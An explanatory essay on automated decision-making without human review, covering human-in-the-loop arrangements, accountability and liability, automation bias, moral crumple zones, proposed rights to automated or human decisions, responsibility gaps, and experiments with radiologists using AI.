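# Automated decisions without human review, and who answers for them

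## What it means to take the human out of the loop

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions a person would otherwise make, such as whether an applicant gets a loan, whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, or which candidates an employer interviews. The software may be a machine-learning model or a short set of fixed rules. Laws and company policies often require an employee or official to check its output before anyone acts on it, an arrangement usually called a "human in the loop". Some systems now run without this check. Their defenders think this can work better than human review, provided someone has agreed in advance to answer for the results. Critics reply that no one can properly answer for a decision if no person made it.

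### One loan, three arrangements

Suppose a bank uses a model to score applications for personal loans. If the model only recommends a decision, and a loan officer must sign off before the applicant hears it, the human is in the loop. If the model issues decisions itself while the officer monitors them and can halt or reverse any that look wrong, she is on the loop. If the model approves an application and the bank sends the money without anyone there ever looking at the file, the human is out of the loop. A bank can also combine these arrangements through selective automation, in which the model decides the clear applications alone and passes the doubtful ones to the officer.

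People can still oversee a system that decides individual cases without them. Staff may audit a month's refusals, change the approval threshold or switch the model off. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, doubt that "fully automated" has a clear meaning, because some human agent always controls the automation and is responsible for it. They also doubt that the term identifies the cases that matter most. Software that only advises a criminal court on a defendant's risk may deserve more attention than software that translates company news with no human help.

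The loop metaphor comes from control engineering, where signals run from a sensor to a controller and back out to a motor, and a person can sit somewhere on that circuit. A loan decision goes out and does not come back. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the metaphor therefore hides what the person does and lets vendors suggest safety without showing any. They note that "on the loop" usually means somebody could intervene but need not. The three labels do usefully record when a person can act relative to the moment the decision takes effect, but not how much she knows by then or how long she has.

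### What the bank hands over

A bank that automates can give up three things, each separately. The first is the task of gathering the data, working out the risk and drafting the letter. The second is decision authority, the right to settle the case rather than only advise on it. The third is the duty to answer for the result.

In ordinary decision support, the model does much of the task and the officer does the rest. A bank might go further and give the model authority over small loans, while its head of lending agrees in advance to answer for every one of them. This is called delegated responsibility. In a third, troubling arrangement, the officer still signs and still takes the complaint when a decision goes wrong, but she has authority in name only, because she has ninety seconds per file and no information that the model lacks.

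Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, offer a way to put a number on this. They keep role responsibility (the duties someone has been given) apart from causal responsibility (what she actually contributes to the outcome), and measure the second with information theory. Let Y be the model's recommendation and X the officer's decision. H(X) is the entropy of her decision, roughly how uncertain an onlooker is about it, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the onlooker has seen the recommendation. Her share is then

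Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The score is 0 if the recommendation completely determines the officer's decision and 1 if her decision is independent of it. Suppose the model recommends approving half of all applicants, and the officer overrides approvals and rejections equally often. She scores about 0.08 if she overrides 1% of recommendations and about 0.47 if she overrides 10%. In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer had participants sort cases with the help of classifiers of varying quality. The formula's predictions correlated strongly with both the share participants contributed and the share they believed they had contributed. The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better classifier. They relied on it too little, and so took on more responsibility than was optimal.

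The measure captures how much a person influences decisions, but not whether she improves them. An officer who ignored the model and tossed a coin would score a perfect 1. The measure is still useful because it shows when a person contributes less to decisions than her job title suggests. When the system is far better than the person, a sensible person mostly follows it, so her causal share is small even if she is formally in charge.

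### Answering and paying

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. When a bank refuses a loan, the bank is the actor and the forum might be an ombudsman, a court or a regulator. Accountability requires all of these parts, so a bank is not accountable if it publishes a page on how its model works but nobody is entitled to question it, or if it answers to an ombudsman who can do nothing about the answer.

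Who can question whom matters as much as whether anyone answers. Loi and Spielkamp give the case of a public employee who ranks job candidates with software that does not suit the post. She is poorly trained and has little time, and her managers want the tool used. When asked for her reasons, she answers truthfully, but her answer is worthless because she does not know why the software ranks as it does or that she should not be using it here. Punishing her would not produce an explanation either. Her managers and the developer have the missing part of the explanation, and a rejected candidate who has no right to question them gets an answer in form only.

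Liability, by contrast, is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty, and it can exist without fault and without any explanation. The clearest example in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) involves asbestos. British workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers in turn had exposed them to asbestos, and no one could tell whose fibres had caused it. The courts made employers pay anyway, and in 2006 the House of Lords set the amount by each employer's share of the exposure, though a given employer might not have caused the illness at all. This is far better for a sick claimant than an unwinnable argument about causes, but the claimant still does not know which employer caused the illness.

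When a faulty lending model wrongly refuses an applicant, compensation repairs that person's loss but does not tell the bank what to fix. Other applicants whom the model wrongly refused may never learn that they have a claim. Public bodies face a further difficulty. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a company whose software makes high-stakes decisions for a government on sounder principles than the government asked for. Citizens end up better off, but officials cannot explain the decisions. That remains a problem for anyone who regards accountability to the governed as part of self-government, and not just a means to good results.

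### Who might answer

The obvious candidate to answer for a decision is the operator, the organisation that uses the system. The bank chose the model, set the threshold and can turn the system off, so it can explain a good deal, though perhaps not why the model weighs an applicant's data as it does. The maker knows more about that and can correct a fault for every customer at once, but sees little of how each bank uses the product. Naming an official gives the forum somebody to summon, but this helps only if the official had a say in buying, testing and stopping the system. Otherwise the bank has only passed the loan officer's problem to someone more senior. An insurer or a compensation fund can pay quickly, and may require safeguards before covering a system, but it cannot explain a decision it took no part in.

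The remaining candidate to answer for a decision is the machine itself. In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil-law rules for robotics. It asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make good any damage they caused. The Commission never proposed such a status. By October 2020 the Parliament had changed its position, and its resolution on civil liability for AI started from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality. An electronic person with an insurance policy could have met claims for damages. But it would have been hard to hold to account, because any penalty would have fallen on whoever had funded it, and the people who designed and deployed it would have had one more party to blame.

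### Why reviewers miss errors

Ben Green, now a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, made the best-known case that keeping a human reviewer, such as the loan officer, is not an easy solution to the problem of who answers for a decision (Green, 2021; published in *Computer Law & Security Review* in 2022). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. Others require that officials keep the discretion to depart from the machine's output, and a third group calls for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green concludes from the evidence that they mostly cannot. Reviewers accept outputs they should reject, and when they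 override the algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases. Working conditions make this worse. Green told the Financial Times that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to get through (reported in Ford School, 2025).

Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. Explanations can make the problem worse. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations led to worse choices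 when they came with a limited but easily readable explanation.

The EDPS paper sets out twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, of which automation bias accounts for only one or two. Two concern the technology: that a system will stay within the conditions its designers foresaw, and that it will hand over to a person when it meets something unusual. Seven concern the meeting of person and machine:

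- that automation leaves human judgement untouched
- that a decision is not automated if somebody supervises it
- that the supervisor has the authority to decide
- that she has working tools for overriding the system
- that people and machines do better together
- that transparency improves oversight
- that oversight can make up for a defective system

The last three concern the supervisor herself, who supposedly knows what to do, is able to do it, and wants the right things.

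Poland's employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In England, an algorithm standardised school exam grades in 2020 and gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm worked. In experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

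Better training and calmer offices would fix some of these problems, but others look harder to fix. Lisanne Bainbridge, whose 1983 article on the ironies of automation the EDPS quotes, pointed out that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, adds that a bank with enough staff to review every decision thoroughly enough to justify it as their own would not have needed the software. A pooled analysis of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Wilson and colleagues cite, also found that people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in decision tasks and where the AI was stronger than the people. Where it was not, combining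 them brought gains.

### What a weak reviewer protects

Green's second, more damaging objection is that requiring human review does harm by making a flawed algorithm seem respectable. An agency can buy a tool it could not otherwise defend, point to the official who has the last word, and blame that official when the tool fails. Vendors can shift blame in the same way. The EDPS paper gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases. Its providers had relied on oncologists to catch the mistakes, but many oncologists lacked the time or the understanding to challenge it. The law can also encourage this practice. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew in 2025, excluded systems in which a human played a role, and Wilson and colleagues see that as an incentive to claim a human in the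 loop without explaining further.

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called the reviewer's position a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones*. She drew the term from accidents in complex automated systems and the press coverage that followed, where people were held responsible despite having limited control over what the machine did. EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers working in industry, explains that a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. The operator is blamed unfairly, which is the reverse of what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where no person can fairly take the blame.

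Chiodo and colleagues work through the standard example, the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in March 2018. The company's safety driver was supposed to keep her hands over the wheel without touching it, since a touch would switch off the self-driving mode. She had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber had not programmed it to recognise someone crossing away from a crosswalk, and it spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before, which is about the length of a human reaction. The driver had been looking down for roughly six seconds, allegedly at her phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. She was inattentive, but the design also required superhuman attention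 from her, and Chiodo and colleagues count it as a further failure that the law held her liable and not the company.

### Repairing review, or doing without it

Chiodo and colleagues think a better loop is possible and try to define "better" precisely. They borrow the oracle machine from computability theory, a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue with the answer. In their model the oracle is a person. A question counts as a real query only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs, and the power to stop the program does not count. They use this definition to distinguish three set-ups.

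If the machine makes no real queries, the person is a trivial monitor. She can let the result through or halt it, but the machine computes the same function whoever she is. If it makes one real query, at the end, her answer is the output, as when a loan officer picks one of several repayment plans generated by the model. This is called an endpoint action and corresponds to a many-one reduction in logic. In an involved interaction, which corresponds to a Turing reduction, the number of real queries has no fixed limit. The loan officer might answer a query about whether a dip in income was parental leave, and the model might use her answer before sending another query about whether overtime should count.

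A loan officer who must sign every decision is in the loop by the ordinary definition, but if she can only sign or block, this classification makes her a trivial monitor. Chiodo and colleagues argue that laws requiring meaningful or effective oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, should push designers towards involved interaction. They concede that each set-up fails in its own way. Trivial monitors get tired, defer to the machine or lack the courage to stop it. An endpoint decision depends on one judgement, with no backup if the screen is confusing or time is short. In involved interaction, long exchanges wear people down, and their many small answers may hardly change the result.

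They also claim to have found an unavoidable trade-off. Each question the model asks reveals something about how it works, so a more involved interaction is easier to explain. But each answer also mixes the person's contribution with the machine's, which makes it harder to establish whose step caused the harm. "Unavoidable" may be too strong, because a bank could rerun a logged file with one of the officer's answers changed and see whether the loan decision flips. The rerun would not settle everything, since a different early answer might have led to different later questions. The argument is theoretical, with no trial in a working bank or agency, and it does not cover systems that run with no human at all.

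Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision before adopting it, and to show empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. This shifts the burden from the official who reviews the cases to the institution that assigns them. It also relies heavily on public review, which has its own shortages of time and expertise. Clyde similarly wants the burden to fall on the executives and engineers who run the system and design the review. He would keep automated decisions out of high-risk settings until the systems can exchange reasons with the people they affect.

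Poor human review does not by itself justify removing the reviewer. If she catches one error in ten, removing her lets that one through with the other nine. Anyone who proposes removing her needs evidence that the system does better alone than with her, and needs someone to take over whatever responsibility she had for the decisions. Green himself warns against simply removing human oversight, but he allows decisions to rest mainly with an algorithm if they call for little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy. A small loan to an applicant with a steady salary might meet both conditions, but a disability claim that depends on how someone copes from day to day would fail the first, however accurate the software.

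## The proposal for a right to an automated decision, and the case against it

In *Automation Rights* (2024), Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, would go much further than Green in letting software decide alone. She argues that where software performs better than people, those it affects should have a right to demand it and institutions should have a duty to use it. She adds that the law should sometimes prohibit human intervention. If a bank's software judged loan applications better than its loan officers, a customer whom an officer turned down could insist that the software decide instead, and the bank might have to keep the officer out of the decision.

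### The double standard

Lobel observes that lawmakers most want a human in the loop where the stakes are highest, even though human mistakes also do the most damage there. She thinks they apply a double standard because they criticize software for its failures without asking how often the person it would replace fails. She points to hundreds of bills, reports and executive orders that would restrict AI, and virtually none that would require it. A 2023 New York bill, for example, would have stopped employers from screening candidates by algorithm unless a person made the final decision. Lobel knows of no law that requires an algorithm where it chooses better than people do.

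She attributes this partly to psychology. People prefer what they already have, feel losses more strongly than gains, distrust whatever seems artificial and overrate their own judgement. She also thinks lawmakers treat separate questions as one. A 2023 California bill would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks, and its supporters defended it as both a safety measure and protection for the state's 60,000 truckers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lobel agrees with him. She would deal with lost jobs through retraining, taxation and social welfare, and decide separately whether an operator makes the truck safer.

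In place of the double standard she proposes comparing machine and human along six axes:

- how well each achieves the desired outcome (accuracy, consistency, safety, speed)
- how far each can expand to serve more people
- how opaque each is, and how well each can explain itself
- how easily others can trace and detect its failures
- how much each is likely to learn and improve
- which liability rules apply to each

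In a shorter version, *The Case for Automation Rights*, Lobel adds the protection of rights and liberties, including equality and privacy.

Lobel's comparison gives the axes no weights, so if a model predicts repayment better than a loan officer but gives worse explanations for refusals, a regulator must still decide which matters more. The first axis also requires an agreed outcome. A bank knows what it wants from a loan, but people disagree about what a parole board is for. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too heavily on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision. A model that predicts whether a claimant will return to work does not address whether she ought to have support in the meantime. Lobel could reply that a hurried official working from a form does not consider that question either. That may be true of a particular office, but scoring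 the model and the official on the same measurable outcome would not reveal that both had left the question out.

### A right, a duty and a ban

Lobel's most persuasive example of a duty to automate concerns criminal records. Some laws entitle people with old convictions to clear their records and regain the vote, but each person has to apply. Lobel cites Colleen Chien, another legal scholar, who would shift that burden to the state and have software do the work. Automation here would give people what the law already grants them, without depriving anyone of a hearing. Lobel also argues, with Cary Coglianese, that government agencies have a constitutional duty to automate where that serves public goals better. In private law, she would build on duties of care, which already require companies to keep up with the state of the art in safety.

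Several of her other examples do not support removing people. She cites a study by Amit Haim in which algorithmic tools improved the work of child-welfare caseworkers but did not replace them. COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, advises judges. Her patent software drafts and checks applications. If these tools work as well as she thinks, they show that people do better with software, which supports a duty to provide the tools rather than a ban on human intervention.

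Lobel also opposes a general right to know that AI made a decision, because disclosure can encourage irrational distrust. This fits poorly with the rest of her proposal, since a right to demand an automated decision is of little use to an applicant who cannot find out whether she has already had one. The applicant would also find it harder to ask the bank useful questions about a refusal, which weakens accountability even if the decision was correct.

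### The autopilot example

Lobel uses commercial aviation to show that the law has already taken control away from people where the risk is greatest. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Pilots train for this, but they give up the controls when aircraft are close together. Lobel argues that if regulators, pilots and passengers accept that arrangement, they can learn to accept autonomous cars, and eventually airliners that fly themselves.

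The rule, known as the reduced vertical separation minimum, supports part of her case. Regulators concluded that an automatic system holds altitude more precisely than a pilot flying by hand, and they required aircraft to have one to enter the airspace. Aviation authorities around the world therefore enforce a duty to deploy automation.

The rule still allows people to intervene. It applies to cruising flight between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where the older minimum was 2,000 feet. The autopilot holds the altitude, but the crew and air traffic control still decide whether the aircraft climbs, diverts or lands. The pilots compare their altimeters, can disconnect the autopilot in turbulence, and must tell controllers if the equipment fails, so that controllers can restore the wider gap. This arrangement keeps a human on the loop. US aviation law also makes the pilot in command directly responsible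 for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. Of the three things an organisation can hand over, the airline has handed over only the task, while decision authority and the duty to answer stay with the pilots.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, searched for laws that forbid human involvement and found none. The closest precedents they offered were mandatory sentencing laws, which restrict a judge much as an algorithm would, and tables that fix workers' compensation for each type of injury. Courts later restored much of judges' sentencing discretion.

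Keeping pilots aboard does not guarantee safety either. Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in MCAS, an automated flight-control system. Boeing had misled the US aviation regulator about MCAS, so the pilots' training materials contained too little information about it. The company had also considered and rejected a warning light that would have alerted pilots when MCAS failed to activate. Lobel could fairly take this as evidence that a human backup is often only nominal. But it would be a poor argument for trusting the automation on its own, since every aircraft of the type had the same flaw.

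### Two partial allies

Lobel proposes a right to an automated decision. Aziz Huq of the University of Chicago considers the opposite right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He examines four justifications for it: that human decisions are more accurate overall, that people need to take part and offer their reasons, that a machine neither reasons nor treats people as individuals, and that machine decisions harm society more widely, especially in how they distribute power. He concludes that none supports a general right. Because people choose a model's data and design, he thinks the dispute is about when a person gets involved, rather than whether one does.

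Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", a standard that covers due process, privacy and equality. His Psyche essay, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, explains why he would not rely on individual appeals. If mostly wealthy parents contest their children's low grades, and the grades were right, lenient reviewers will add errors. He would therefore review the tool's overall performance.

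Huq borrows an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil that shows what this could miss. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one official looked into the result. A review of the tool's overall performance might have found it well above average and still left Taylor without help. An appeal is worth having for people in her position even if other appeals introduce mistakes, and an agency could limit those mistakes by auditing appeals too.

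Huq agrees with Lobel only in part. He would keep machines out of decisions that involve moral judgement, and out of any case where the thing to be predicted has no good measure. An employer that cannot measure job performance, for example, should not have a machine evaluate its employees. He removes an obstacle to Lobel's proposal but does not argue for a duty to automate. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his position as a demand for better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

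Andrew Keane Woods, also a legal scholar, is closer to Lobel on the facts. His *Robophobia* defines the term as a bias against robots, algorithms and other nonhuman deciders, and collects evidence of it from hospitals, courts and roads. Patients in several studies preferred a human provider even when researchers told them the machine was more effective. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had trusted an algorithm lost almost all faith in it after seeing it make one mistake, but forgave the same mistake in a person. Woods sees the demand for a human in the loop as another sign of this bias, because it puts human involvement ahead of results. In Huq's example of the harm this can do, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure in 2018 and stopped using a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes, and the people who took over found far fewer.

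Some of Woods's comparisons are weaker than they look. He contrasts the uproar over the pedestrian killed by Uber's test car with the 1,010 people who died in crashes with human drivers in Arizona in 2018, but those drivers covered far more miles than Uber did. He also cites Tesla's figure of one crash per 3.34 million miles with its semi-autonomous features on, against one per 492,000 miles for American cars in general. The Tesla figure reflects a person and a machine driving together, and drivers tend to use such features on motorways, where crashes are rarer.

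Woods himself gives good reasons for caution. A system can reduce deaths overall but increase them for one group, and he thinks lawmakers might reasonably reject such a system, particularly if the group has suffered discrimination before. Even a helpful algorithm can give the company that owns it too much power and too little accountability, and people sometimes trust machines too much. Averages on Lobel's first axis would not show any of these problems.

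### What else people are there to do

Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether machines should decide, but they object to the assumption that adding a person to a machine will combine the strengths of both. They say lawmakers who assume this fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The psychologist Paul Fitts drew up the original list in 1951, for air traffic control. A person working with a machine forms a new system with its own weaknesses. The person may slow the machine down without improving its decisions, lose skills through lack of practice, or miss what a badly designed screen fails to show.

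This is a problem both for Lobel's opponents, who often add a person and assume that will help, and for Lobel. Each of her axes compares machine with human and leaves out the combination of the two, which is what most hospitals and agencies would be choosing. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, studied five legal responses to automation and found that simply adding or removing a person tended to leave the value that lawmakers wanted to protect less secure than before.

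Crootof and colleagues also list nine functions that a person in the loop can serve, of which only the first is mainly about accuracy.

| Function | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, adapt the result to an unusual case or counter bias |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person whose case it is |
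| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risks |
| Friction | Slow the system down |
| Warm body | Keep a job |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system |

Audits and performance targets can help correct errors, and they may find patterns that no single reviewer would notice, but unusual cases are harder to catch this way. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the hospital can give a blood transfusion. That assumption is reasonable for nearly everyone, but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A doctor who knows the patient can adjust the estimate, but the software would still pass an audit of its average accuracy. If no doctor reviews the estimate, someone has to give the patient a way to raise the problem before treatment.

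Removing people can also do serious harm when the software is bad. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud, charge claimants and start taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no one involved. An audit later found that 93% of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of human review exactly. Lobel's rule would not have allowed MIDAS, which plainly did not outperform people. But applying the rule would have required testing the system first, and its errors came to light only after it had accused thousands of people.

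A resilient system needs someone who can stop it and knows when to, even if no person approves each decision. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile on its way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, trusted a "funny feeling" that the report was wrong. Woods thinks people retell such stories because they fear losing control, and that the data on runaway machines are thin. He may be right about machines in general, but in nuclear warning a single failure could outweigh decades of better average performance.

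The institution can do some of the justifying itself. A bank can explain why it uses a model and tell each applicant the main reasons for a refusal. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. A human spokesperson might restore that sense of legitimacy, but could do so just as well with a false explanation, so it is weak evidence that the justification is good.

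In the weaker version of the dignitary function, people need a chance to give their side and challenge the result, which a right of appeal can provide. In the stronger version, it is disrespectful for a machine to settle an important matter in someone's life, however well it does so, and no later audit or appeal can answer that objection. But a loan officer who spends ninety seconds on each file does not show much respect either, so anyone who holds the stronger view has to demand much better human review than most institutions provide.

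The remaining functions are easier to separate from the decision. A clerk can help an applicant use the system without deciding anything, as long as the applicant does not mistake her for the decision-maker. Programmers can build in delays. Nobody outside the institution loses much when a purely symbolic reviewer leaves. The reviewer loses her job, but that is a reason to protect her livelihood, and Crootof and colleagues warn that professions tend to present concern about jobs as concern about accuracy.

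Accountability is harder to transfer. Crootof and colleagues think a person in the loop can legitimately answer for a decision if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make it. A head of lending who chose and tested the system might meet those conditions for the system as a whole, but not for any single loan. Whether that is enough depends on what answering for a decision involves.

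### Judges who could stand trial

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that those who judge should themselves be liable to be judged. This is a reason to keep human judges that does not depend on their accuracy. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that she could one day be the defendant, and this makes the judgement a form of self-rule. Because a machine does not face that prospect, they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

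Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect the idea to mercy in a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. Someone who can imagine herself in the dock may spare a defendant whom the rules would punish, and they hold that such mercy cannot be automated, even in principle. Their reason is deontic, meaning it concerns what people owe one another rather than which system gets better results, so it would still apply if machines became superior on all of Lobel's axes.

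Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves. Human judges may need to be vulnerable to their own judgements for democracy to achieve those ends, but AI judges might achieve them by other means. One possible substitute is to make the voters and legislators who adopt an algorithm subject to it themselves, which could discourage careless or cruel rules. This would not reproduce mercy as Henderson and Brennan-Marquez understand it, because a legislator who approves a rule in advance has no particular defendant in front of her.

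The argument is strongest for juries, whose members come from the people they judge. It is weaker for a senior judge who will never need housing assistance, and weaker still for a bank. A loan officer could easily need a loan one day, but few people would call refusing one an act of self-government. In criminal trials, the argument conflicts with Lobel less than it seems to, because Huq's more modest limits would already keep machines out of most of them.

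### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the responsibility gap in 2004, in an article about machines that go on learning after they leave the factory. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots". He imagined an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender, and asked who could be tried for the crime. The programmers had warned that the system might choose its own targets unpredictably. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but did not order this attack. The machine cannot suffer punishment in any meaningful sense. Put as premises and conclusions, the combined argument runs:

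1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Machines that learn can act in ways that neither their makers nor their operators could foresee or control.
3. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
4. So such machines can cause harm for which it is fair to blame nobody.
5. In war, it is permissible to kill only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths.
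6. So it is wrong to send such machines to kill.

If the fifth premise is true, an autonomous weapon would still be wrong to use even if it killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, as Woods hopes. But the argument does not cover every autonomous weapon, because systems that only shoot down incoming missiles rarely cause a death that someone must answer for. Crootof and colleagues note that by 2016 more than thirty countries had air and missile defences with autonomous modes under human supervision.

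The second premise is open to doubt, because people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing each instance. A commander who knows that a weapon misreads one surrender in fifty can tell that it will kill some surrendering soldiers, even if she cannot tell which ones. If she deploys it anyway, she is to blame for that choice. The same goes for a bank that knows how often its model refuses people who would have repaid. The gap then covers only harms that careful testing could not have revealed. Such harms also occur without machines, as when a soldier makes a reasonable mistake under fire.

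Someone could agree in advance to answer for what remains. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed this for military robots in 2015, calling it "blank check" responsibility. A person of high enough rank would accept responsibility for whatever the machine did, even if the agreement was her only connection to it. This would give investigators someone to question and punish, and give that person a strong reason to test the weapon and ground it when in doubt. For this to be fair, she would need the power to refuse, which a junior officer under orders does not have.

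She is not guilty just because she freely agreed to take responsibility. If she tested the machine properly and it then did something no one could have predicted, punishing her is like making an employer pay for a cancer it may not have caused. The arrangement can be fair because she accepted the risk, but it is closer to liability than to blame. The same is true of a maker or operator who accepts responsibility in advance.

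John Danaher argued in 2016 that this leaves a "retribution gap". People who suffer a serious harm often want a wrongdoer to punish, and compensation does not satisfy that wish, so he warned that they may look for a scapegoat. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain hit another vessel, and ten sailors died. Crootof and colleagues describe how a confusing navigation system let steering control pass to the wrong station without the helmsmen noticing. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then spent nearly half a billion dollars on a modified version of the system. A human commander was in charge throughout, so this was a moral crumple zone and not a true retribution gap, but it shows how readily an institution finds a scapegoat.

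The implications of Danaher's point depend on whether the wish for blame is justified. If nobody did wrong, nobody deserves a grieving family's anger, and punishing someone to relieve it would be unjust. The institution might still owe the family more than money, such as a full account of what happened, an apology, and proof that it has corrected the fault. Someone who thinks justice requires retribution will not accept these as substitutes. But that view supports a ban on autonomous weapons far more readily than a ban on automated loan decisions, since people don't normally demand that someone be punished for mistakenly refusing a loan.

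### What evidence could settle

Several premises in this dispute are empirical. Trials can show whether a model predicts better than an official, and whether letting the official overrule it makes the results worse, as some experiments with doctors suggest. The answers may differ from one hospital or bank to the next, so Lobel's duty to deploy would need evidence from the place where the system will run. Engineers can test how far a learning machine departs from what its makers expected, which bears on the second premise of the responsibility-gap argument. Danaher's prediction that people will keep looking for someone to blame can also be tested.

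Other premises are moral. No experiment can show how much accuracy is worth giving up for a better explanation, whether a defendant is owed a judge who could also be put on trial, or whether killing in war requires a person who can justly be blamed. Lobel and Brennan-Marquez could agree on every error rate and still disagree about robot judges.

The claim that a machine "performs better" rests on a value judgment as well as a measurement, because somebody must first choose what counts as good performance. Hardly anyone disputes that choice for decisions about altitude, defective pipes, or criminal records that the law already allows a person to clear. For parole or disability benefits, choosing the measure is a large part of the decision, and a legislature that made automation compulsory would be making that choice for everyone in advance.

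## Experiments on when to remove the human: radiologists and fact-checkers

When a decision has an agreed right answer, researchers can test whether human review improves on the software's decisions by comparing how people, software, and people using the software handle the same cases. Nikhil Agarwal, an economist at MIT, and his co-authors have run such tests with professional radiologists and with members of the public who checked facts. Both times, the best results came from letting software decide some cases alone and leaving the rest to people. Showing people the software's output added surprisingly little.

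### Radiologists with and without an AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 former patients. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, so the task resembled their ordinary work. The AI was CheXpert, an academic program trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each of several conditions. The main analysis covers two broad ones: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it.

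The radiologists always had the X-ray. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologists also had the AI's probabilities and whether they had the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), which gave four conditions. The AI, CheXpert, works only from the image, so only the radiologists could use the history.

Radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing one group with another would have required a far larger sample, so the researchers mostly compared each radiologist with herself. Most of the radiologists never saw the same case twice. A group of 33 in Vietnam read sixty cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case so that they would forget the earlier one. Another 35 read fifty cases first without the AI and then with it. The repeat readings let the researchers see how a radiologist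 changed her mind about a particular patient.

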